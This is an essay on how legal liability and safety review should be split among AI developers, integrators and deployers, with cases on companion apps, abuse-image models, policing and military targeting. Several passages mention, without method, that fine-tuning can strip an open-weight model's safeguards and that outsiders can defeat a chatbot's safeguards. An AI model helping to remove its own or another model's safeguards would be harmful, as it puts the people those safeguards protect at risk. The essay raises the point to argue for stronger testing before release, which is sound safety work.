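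*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) finds that when users generate images of child sexual abuse, the people responsible for the model, including researchers and independent programmers, may also face criminal consequences. Liability can depend on the type of image, the model's intended purpose and the rules for moderating content. A developer that published an image model with no safeguards could therefore be in a worse position than one whose safeguards the firm had to remove.

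*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that removing a model's guardrails should reduce the developer's liability and increase the liability of deployers and users. Its example is a model that customers use over a network. The argument is less convincing for open weights, because a developer that publishes them knows that a short training run can undo much of its safety work. A victim might call such fragile safeguards a design defect. A court would then have to decide whether a safer design was possible, or whether the only safer choice was not to publish.

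#### Work that triggers several tests

Custom work triggers more tests than anything else a developer does. If the developer itself fine-tunes the model for a foreign army's fire-control system, it would need a licence to export that copy, and the army would have a much stronger reason to review the model as part of a weapon. If the army used it for crimes, the engineers would struggle to deny knowing its purpose. An American court could also find that they had substantially participated in designing the finished product. Only the AI Act would add no duties, because it excludes purely military systems.

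### Reasons not to look

A developer's own safety research can become evidence against it. In *Garcia*, research by Google's employees helped make it plausible that Google knew the companion app was defective. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited cases about banks to explain what counts as knowledge. In one, a Wells Fargo investigator had allegedly examined a fraudster's accounts and "quickly concluded" that there was unusual activity. An appeals court held that this and other allegations could show that the bank actually knew of his fraud. In another, the claim that a bank had disregarded red flags was not enough on its own.

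Under these rulings, a bank that investigates but keeps the account is easier to sue than one that ignores the signs. A bank that investigates and then closes the account is safer than either, because it has stopped helping. The rule therefore discourages investigation mainly by companies that want to keep the customer whatever they find. A developer with one very large, slightly suspicious customer could easily be in that position.

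*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) predicted this problem for language models. It warned that if the law requires recklessness or a more culpable state of mind, companies that create models might avoid liability by not finding out what their models say or why.

A duty to publish test results can have a similar effect. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built an economic model in which firms gather more information about their products' risks if they may keep bad news to themselves. An invented example shows why. A test of a model costs €1 million and is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Good news would earn the developer an extra €3 million, and publishing bad news would cost it €3 million. If the developer must publish either result, the gain and loss cancel out on average, and it is left with the cost of the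 test. If it can hide bad news, and customers cannot tell hidden results from no test at all, its average profit is

0.5 × €3 million − €1 million = €0.5 million.

The firm would therefore run the test only if it could hide a bad result. But customers benefit from knowing what firms already know, so Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. The same is true when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, firms have no reason to care whether they reveal the risk, since they must pay for the harm anyway. A law can also require the test itself, as the AI Act does for the most powerful models, though regulators then have to judge whether the developer tested hard enough.

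There is evidence of such behaviour in other industries. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) writes that many corporations have delayed or reduced their legal responsibility by controlling the research that victims need to prove what caused their injuries. Much of her evidence comes from biomedicine. Her earlier article on environmental law, *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004), finds that when the stakes are high, polluters resist producing information that could incriminate them and pay to discredit public research.

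AI developers don't fit this pattern neatly. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse that a plaintiff's lawyer could quote in court. But the companies had usually closed the accounts before publishing, so the reports are poor evidence of what a company does when it wants to keep the customer.

### Reasons not to help

American lawyers have long advised component makers to stay out of their customers' design work. *Non-Involvement in Design of End Product Can Help Limit Exposure* (2009), a note to clients from the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a Minnesota court's refusal to clear a motor maker of liability. The motor maker had consulted repeatedly with a ventilator manufacturer, taken part in the design and recommended which motor to use. In the same period, courts in New Jersey and Florida ruled for the makers of a truck chassis and a lawnmower engine, who had stayed out of the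 design. The firm suggested that suppliers keep "eager and well-intentioned" sales staff and engineers out of "this product liability trap".

Suppose the companion app's start-up asks the developer's engineers whether the app should end a conversation when a teenager mentions suicide. The engineers may know better than anyone how the model behaves after 200 messages. A cautious lawyer might tell them to send only a link to the general documentation, because if they answer in detail and the app still fails, their emails could help prove that they took part in designing it.

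Under American law, technical advice alone does not make a developer liable, so a developer should be able to share its test results or report a known error at little risk. The risk grows as its engineers make more of the decisions about the system. But developers may not know how much involvement a court will allow, and saying nothing is certainly safe. The EU directive has no participation rule, so it gives developers less reason to avoid helping.

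The Hodgson Russ note is good evidence of what lawyers advise but not of how often engineers follow the advice. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to help large customers, as Google allegedly did with Character Technologies. They lose the least by refusing the small start-ups that most need help.

Juries could also weaken a developer's reasons to invest in safety, if the developer expects them to shift blame away from its AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found in an experiment with mock jurors that blame can move from an AI system to the person using it or the person harmed. In 23 records, or 24 percent, it moved only to the victim. In many American states, victims who bear more than half the fault recover nothing. If an injury there cost $1 million and the jury raised the victim's share from 45 to 55 percent, the award would fall from $550,000 to zero.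 The mock jurors were not deciding real cases, and the experiment involved harm from carelessness, not deliberate misuse.

### A review without the developer

The state has the legal duty to review a weapon, but the developer has knowledge the state lacks and much of the influence. The army's lawyers must decide whether the targeting platform is lawful, but nobody at the developer has to take part in the review, and the people who know the model's weaknesses only have to give the lawyers the information the contract requires. A separate team at the developer may meanwhile be training the next version to refuse some military requests. The Wire objects that company safety teams now make important choices about warfare without a democratic mandate or any treaty duty.

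Both sides in the California case over Claude argued about safety, but according to Tech Policy Press' *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*, neither acknowledged that the law of war also limited what they could do together. But the court had to decide whether the government could exclude a supplier, and a legal review of Claude's uses would not have answered that.

One advantage of this arrangement is that government lawyers have less financial interest in the result than a developer, which would gain a sale from approval. The lawyers may still feel pressure to approve a system that commanders want.

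### What pushes the other way

Even if a developer has not been wilfully blind, it might still be criminally reckless. Just Security describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated advice to muzzle and train them. A jury convicted her of murder, and the California Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering someone's life could be enough for murder. By analogy, a developer might face charges if it ignored repeated, credible warnings that its model was helping to cause a specific and imminent harm. Prosecutors would find such a case hard to win. When Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide over fuel-tank fires in its Pinto cars, the jury acquitted the company.

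A safe harbour rewards developers that look for misuse by protecting them from liability, as copyright law does for internet providers that cut off repeat infringers. But companies have a reason to seek that protection only if they could be liable without it. The record companies in *Cox* argued that the copyright safe harbour would have no effect if providers could ignore infringers without consequence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court answered that the safe harbour is only a defence and creates no liability.

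AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* notes that the Cox ruling protects companies even when a continuing relationship with their customers would let them monitor those customers. Watching for infringement therefore gives a developer little added protection under copyright law.

A duty to ask can work even when a company faces no other liability. An exporter that ignores a red flag can be liable for failing to ask, whatever it knew. Such a duty could have made a difference in the companion case, where the developer might have asked whether children use the app and how the start-up checks their ages. It would do little about the abusive-image app, because a developer that publishes its model's weights has nobody in particular to ask.

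Contracts can make it safer for a developer to help. Hodgson Russ advises suppliers to negotiate indemnities, under which the customer agrees to cover the supplier's losses. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract can determine whether the original developer or the company that adapts its model bears the risk. A bank could indemnify the developer and get detailed safety advice in return, but the same promise from a two-person start-up would be worth very little after a large verdict. An indemnity can also make the developer less careful, because someone else has agreed to pay for its mistakes.

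Reputation can influence a company even when the law requires nothing, but its influence is strongest when the company's name is on the product. Most people who use a companion app don't know whose model it runs on, and the family in the bombed house would have even less chance of finding out.

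## How should responsibility and review be divided along the chain?

Most of the law on dividing liability among the parties that shape an AI system is much older than general-purpose models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated this liability, but that is an overstatement, since the EU's product liability directive has rules for components.

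Proposals for dividing responsibility and review more deliberately differ on who should come first. One would hold only the integrator responsible, because it chose the use. Another would make the developer share strict liability, because it profits from every use and can fix a fault for everyone at once. Others would increase each company's duties with its knowledge, control and closeness to the harm, or have an independent reviewer examine the finished system. A legislature could combine several of these, since review takes place before any harm and liability applies afterwards.

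### The integrator answers alone

The model was used to rank burglary suspects only because the software firm decided to build a tool for it. That decision matters because, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains, the developer of a single-purpose system knows the purpose from the start and often works on it with the deployer, while the developer of a general-purpose model is much further from any eventual harm. The law seldom makes people pay for harm they could not foresee. Holding only the integrator responsible would also give injured people one obvious company to sue and let developers sell to small firms without investigating them.

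Colorado partly adopted this idea in 2026, in a law on discrimination by automated tools that influence important decisions. The law divides fault between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame. But the developer is not liable for a use that it did not intend, advertise or contract for, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. That rule suits hiring software, which has an obvious purpose. It is harder to say what the developer of a general-purpose model intended, especially if its usage policy bans hiring decisions but its advertisements show recruiters using the model.

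An integrator that is held solely responsible may be unable to find or fix the fault. BSR, a non-profit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, observes in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) that the companies closest to a use may be best placed to spot its risks but often lack the money and skills to deal with them. If a model misreads decimal points, an integrator can add a check, but it usually cannot retrain the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that recording a company as the owner of a finished system should not make it responsible for layers it cannot control.

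Defenders of the integrator-only rule can reply that the integrator chose the model and could have asked for test results or a promise of compensation before signing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* treats the split between developer and deployer as mostly a matter for contract law, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. A hospital group can negotiate, but a two-person start-up has to accept the developer's standard terms, and the people its product hurts never signed anything. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, Colorado's law voids contract terms that protect a company from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination.

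### The developer shares strict liability

Some risks are much easier to reduce in the model than in each product built on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data. The developer can prevent this more reliably than integrators who each add their own overlapping safeguards. If the developer had to pay for the resulting harm however careful it had been, it would have a strong reason to fix the problem in the model.

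The argument from profit is partly about fairness and partly about incentives. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to use the law of unjust enrichment, which lets courts take away profits that a company made unfairly at others' expense. The scholars who propose this expect developers to design safer products if harm costs them money.

Strict liability also spares injured people from proving who was careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses the legal scholar David Vladeck's view that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI. The paper favors examining how a person and an AI system shared the planning of a task, but it accepts that strict liability serves victims better when the evidence needed for this is unavailable.

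If the developer had to cover the losses, it would be paying for other companies' carelessness. It would probably raise its prices for careful and careless integrators alike, and integrators would have less reason to test their products. BSR also doubts that developers can deal with every risk inside the model, because when they train it, they don't yet know how it will be used.

Supporters can answer with narrower versions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours "strict, limited, and exclusive" developer liability only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The developer alone would be liable, within limits and without proof of fault. Ordinary law would still cover other harms, such as a wrongful arrest.

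*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would borrow from the American "superfund" system for cleaning up polluted land. Each contributor would be liable for its share and would have to produce evidence to reduce it. In the burglary case, the developer, the software firm and the police, rather than the arrested man, would have to explain what their parts of the system did. Courts would still need a starting point for the shares. The paper also mentions a public fund for vaccine injuries, where about 60 percent of awards come from settlements that leave open whether a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could help people who were clearly hurt by an AI product but cannot show which layer failed.

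### Many hands and degrees of complicity

Moral philosophy offers some support for basing each company's duties on what it knew and did. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, while writing about government officials. He argued for judging individuals by their own contributions, rather than blaming only the person at the top or the whole organisation.

His approach avoids the easy mistake of dividing a fixed amount of blame among everyone in a supply chain. If ten people push a stranger's car into a river, each is much more than a tenth as blameworthy as someone who did it alone. The cost of the car is fixed, however, so a court still has to divide that cost among them. A developer can therefore deserve serious blame and owe a small share of the damages, or the reverse.

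In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that contributing to someone else's wrong is worse when the wrong could not have happened without the contribution. Help that might have been essential also counts, so a supplier cannot excuse itself completely by saying that a competitor would have sold the same thing. They also consider how central the help was to the wrong, how grave the wrong was, and whether the helper knew, or should have known, what it was contributing to.

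The foreign security agency's surveillance tool shows how these factors can conflict. The model that analyses people's posts is far more central to the tool than the one that debugged the code, but the analysis model's developer may know nothing about the tool. Every factor would count against an engineer who adapted a model to recognise protest organisers.

A legislator could fairly object that this is a way of thinking about blame and gives companies no rule to follow. It doesn't settle how much knowledge makes up for a minor role. Any rule based on knowledge also favours companies that avoid learning about their customers, as present law already does. Courts could reduce that advantage by counting what a company should have known. *Acting with AI* adds that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logs. As with zero data retention, much would depend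 on why the developer had not kept them.

### Cause, contribute or directly linked

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies a test based on their degree of involvement in a harm. A company may cause the harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. The examples in the table come from BSR.

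| Connection | Example | What the company should do | Remedy for the people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A firm designs an app to "undress" people in photographs | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in providing it |
| Contributes to it | A firm sells an image app with no safeguards against nude pictures of real people | Stop contributing, and use its influence to reduce the remaining harm | Provide it or cooperate in providing it |
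| Is directly linked to it | Outsiders defeat a chatbot's strong safeguards and use it for disinformation | Use its influence, and try to gain more if it has too little | Not required, though it may help |

Remedy can mean money, an apology, rehabilitation or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. A company that is only linked to a harm still has duties. In a letter about supply chains, John Ruggie (2016), who led the drafting of the principles, wrote that ending the relationship must be an option, particularly if the abuse is severe and nothing improves within a reasonable time.

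Most disputes about AI suppliers will be over whether a company contributed to a harm or was only linked to it, since only contributors owe a remedy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) that a contribution must be substantial. In one of its scenarios, a company sells worker-monitoring software with too few safeguards to a business whose record made abuse more likely. The seller has contributed to the harm when the customer uses the software to find and dismiss people who are organising a union. In another scenario, a university says it wants the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff. The seller has not contributed substantially, because neither the stated use nor the customer suggested a serious risk.

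Under the OECD guidance, a company that is at first only linked to a harm can come to contribute to it if it keeps the relationship going and does nothing about the harm. The developer in the surveillance case would at first be linked to the detentions at most. If its investigators worked out what the code was for and left the account open, it would move towards contributing, even though American courts might still not hold it liable. The company whose engineers helped design the companion app was probably a contributor from the start.

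BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) lists customising a product in ways that make misuse more likely as one sign that a company contributed to harm. It also considers how good the company's precautions were. A developer that foresaw a misuse and built good safeguards is more likely to be classed as linked to the harm than as contributing to it, in which case it would owe no remedy. This rewards developers for taking care, but it can leave an injured person with a claim only against an insolvent app maker. It also gives the developer a financial interest in rating its own safeguards as good, so someone else should rate them.

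The test is not legally enforceable by itself, because the UN principles are not binding law and the OECD standards behind the guidance are voluntary. A guide summarised in CADE's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation* recommends that legislators reflect the three relationships in their rules. That could work for a duty to act, since companies at every stage have some influence. It would be riskier as a rule on compensation. The line between contributing to harm and being linked to it is often blurred, as BSR itself accepts, and a victim could wait years while companies argued about it.

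To solve part of this problem, BSR proposes that when several companies must help to put a harm right, a single point of contact should coordinate the work and deal with the people affected. This would stop the companies from blaming one another while nobody acts. The man in the burglary case could then complain once, probably to the police force or the software firm, without having to find out whose model the software used.

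### An independent reviewer for the finished system

Liability and remedies cannot help someone a bomb has already killed. A reviewer who tests the assembled system before it is used can find faults that none of its makers could see in their own parts. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes military AI as networked and layered systems and warns against regulating it as if it were a single weapon.

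The reviewer must also be independent of the companies, which profit from approval. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, say military buyers must keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. They want states to publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates and testing procedures, so that suppliers can design for those standards from the start. The contract can then set out what the supplier must prove and who is accountable for particular failures. An army that badly wants a system is not fully independent either, so its reviewers should not report to the commanders who asked for it.

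Independent review would be slow and could give false confidence. There are too few experts, and a system may change the week after its approval. Human Rights Watch itself says that simulations and other tests give only a partial picture of how these systems fail, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. If an approved system caused harm, every company in the chain might cite the approval in its defense.

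A reasonable reply is to review fewer systems and keep liability in place after review. The UN principles already warn companies that careful checks will not automatically absolve them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra scrutiny for military systems that meet two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and it must have some autonomy in making or advising on decisions to use lethal force. The test is based on what the system does, regardless of labels such as "human in the loop". A model that ranks targets would probably meet both conditions, while one that orders spare parts would not.

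Human Rights Watch goes further and wants states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have safeguards in place. That would give reviewers time to catch up. But Goussac and Boulanin describe armies under strong pressure to buy AI faster, so few armies seem likely to agree. For civilian products, a legislature could reserve independent review for systems that can deprive people of their liberty or endanger children. The federal bills before Congress would involve government evaluators, but would focus them more on powerful models than on the products that integrators build with them.

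### What prevention costs

An invented example shows why it can be a mistake to put all the responsibility in one place. Suppose 1,000 integrators build products on one model, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 million harm. The expected harm is

1,000 × 0.01 × $5 million = $50 million.

Each integrator can spend $20,000 on testing, which halves its own risk. The developer can spend $5 million on one change to the model, which cuts every integrator's risk by 30 percent.

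| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Every integrator tests | $20 million | $25 million | $45 million |
| The developer fixes the model | $5 million | $35 million | $40 million |
| Both | $25 million | $17.5 million | $42.5 million |

The developer's fix alone is the cheapest option. Once it is in place, testing would reduce an ordinary integrator's expected harm by only $17,500, which is less than the test's $20,000 cost. But suppose one integrator sells a medical app with a 4 percent risk. The fix reduces its expected harm from $200,000 to $140,000, and testing would cut that by another $70,000, so the test is still well worth paying for.

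If only integrators were liable, they would all test, but the developer would have no direct reason to make the fix. Making only the developer liable would get the fix made, but the medical firm would then have no financial reason to test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws the general lesson from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law: liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply, but if several parties can each reduce it, any party that escapes liability will tend to do too little.

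With these numbers, splitting every loss equally would work. The fix would cost the developer $5 million and save it $7.5 million, so the developer would make it. Testing would save the medical firm $35,000, so that firm would test. An ordinary integrator would save only $8,750, so it would not. Different numbers would require a different split, and no court will know the actual figures this precisely.

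The example assumes every company can pay the damages it owes. An integrator with only $300,000 cannot lose more than that, however large the harm. Even if it alone were liable, halving a 1 percent risk would save it only $1,500 on average, so it would skip the $20,000 test. Compulsory insurance could change that if insurers charged more to cover untested products. Making the developer cover what the integrator cannot pay would compensate the victims, but would not by itself make the integrator more careful.

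Better incentives to take care cannot stop deliberate misuse. A firm that sells a tool for finding protesters does not regard their arrest as a harm to avoid, and testing would only help the tool find more of them, so someone has to refuse to supply the firm or shut it down.

The totals also measure harm only in money. After the developer's fix, the model would still contribute to seven harms on average, and universal testing would prevent half of them at about $5.7 million per harm prevented. The example counts this as a waste because each harm costs $5 million, but if the harms were deaths, many people would want the testing as well as the fix. BSR rejects the idea that benefits can cancel out harm to people's rights, though it accepts that perfect prevention is impossible and that companies may deal with the most severe risks first.

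### Checks for each way of supplying a model

A developer that hosts its model can ask what a customer plans to build before it opens the account. BSR recommends checking the customer's human rights record, conditions in the country and the ways that others might misuse the product, as well as sanctions lists. The number of customers limits how thorough these checks can be. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* reports that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year. Spending two hours on each of 18,000 customers would take 36,000 hours, or roughly 20 full-time staff for a year, and spending 40 hours on each would take roughly 400 staff.

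The UN principles let a company with too many business partners to check each one concentrate on the areas of greatest risk. A developer could ask every customer a few questions, and ask many more of police suppliers, military contractors and makers of companion apps. The answers are useful even if some customers lie, because the developer can compare them with later requests. If a firm said it was building a translation service but then asks the model to score suspects, the developer has good reason to look closer. Honest answers also give the developer knowledge that a court might use against it, so these questions will work best if the law requires every developer to ask them.

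A developer that finds a problem must choose between warning the integrator and suspending it at once. A warning is fair if a medical app has a fault that its maker can correct in a day, but it would be a poor response to a tool that is helping police find people they will torture. Under the UN principles, a company should act faster when the abuse is more severe, and should also consider whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people. Closing a companion app overnight, for example, could distress the teenagers who depend on it. An integrator should be able to appeal, since a rival might have made up the complaint.

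Incident reports help developers protect other integrators from a fault that one has found. If a pharmacy reports that the model in its app misreads decimal points, the developer can warn every other customer that handles doses and start work on a fix. BSR wants such notices sent in both directions along the chain, but cautions that too much detail could help attackers or overwhelm recipients. The pharmacy may also fear that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Regulators could collect reports and publish the fault without naming the reporter, though anyone injured should still be able to get the facts from the company.

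A developer that sells through a cloud company may not know who its customers are. CSR.dk's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* explains that suppliers in this position need their sales partners to check how buyers will use the product. The developer could require the cloud company to ask customers the same questions the developer would ask, investigate alerts and report confirmed misuse back. The cloud company could do this without sharing the prompts of a customer such as a bank, because the developer needs to know about the fault or breach but seldom needs the whole conversation.

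On a closed network, neither the developer nor the host can watch how the model is used, but the network can keep records. The contract could require logs that users cannot alter and let an auditor with a security clearance read a sample of them. The auditor would compare the requests with the usage terms and tell the developer only whether there had been a breach and of what kind. In the Claude dispute, a monitor was already recording risk scores that Anthropic could not read, so an auditor could have started with those. The government might choose the auditor and classify the findings, which would weaken this check. An auditor who also reported to a legislative committee would be harder to ignore. Armies may refuse even this, in which case a developer that cares about its usage terms has to decide whether to sell without any way to check that they are followed.

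For open weights, nearly all the checking has to happen before release. Others can easily remove a model's safeguards, so testing it only as the developer trained it isn't enough. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* describes research in which training on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened safeguards. It also cites a study of techniques for improving a finished model, many of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Testers should therefore remove the safeguards, connect the model to search engines and other software, and then measure what it can do.

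If the stripped model proved very good at producing sexual images of real people, the developer could remove more of the relevant training data and test again, or keep the weights private and offer hosted access. If developers withheld weights too readily, users would lose benefits such as being able to inspect and repair a model themselves. An outside tester would be a useful check, because a developer racing a competitor may release weights too early, and one that sells hosted access may exaggerate the danger of releasing them.
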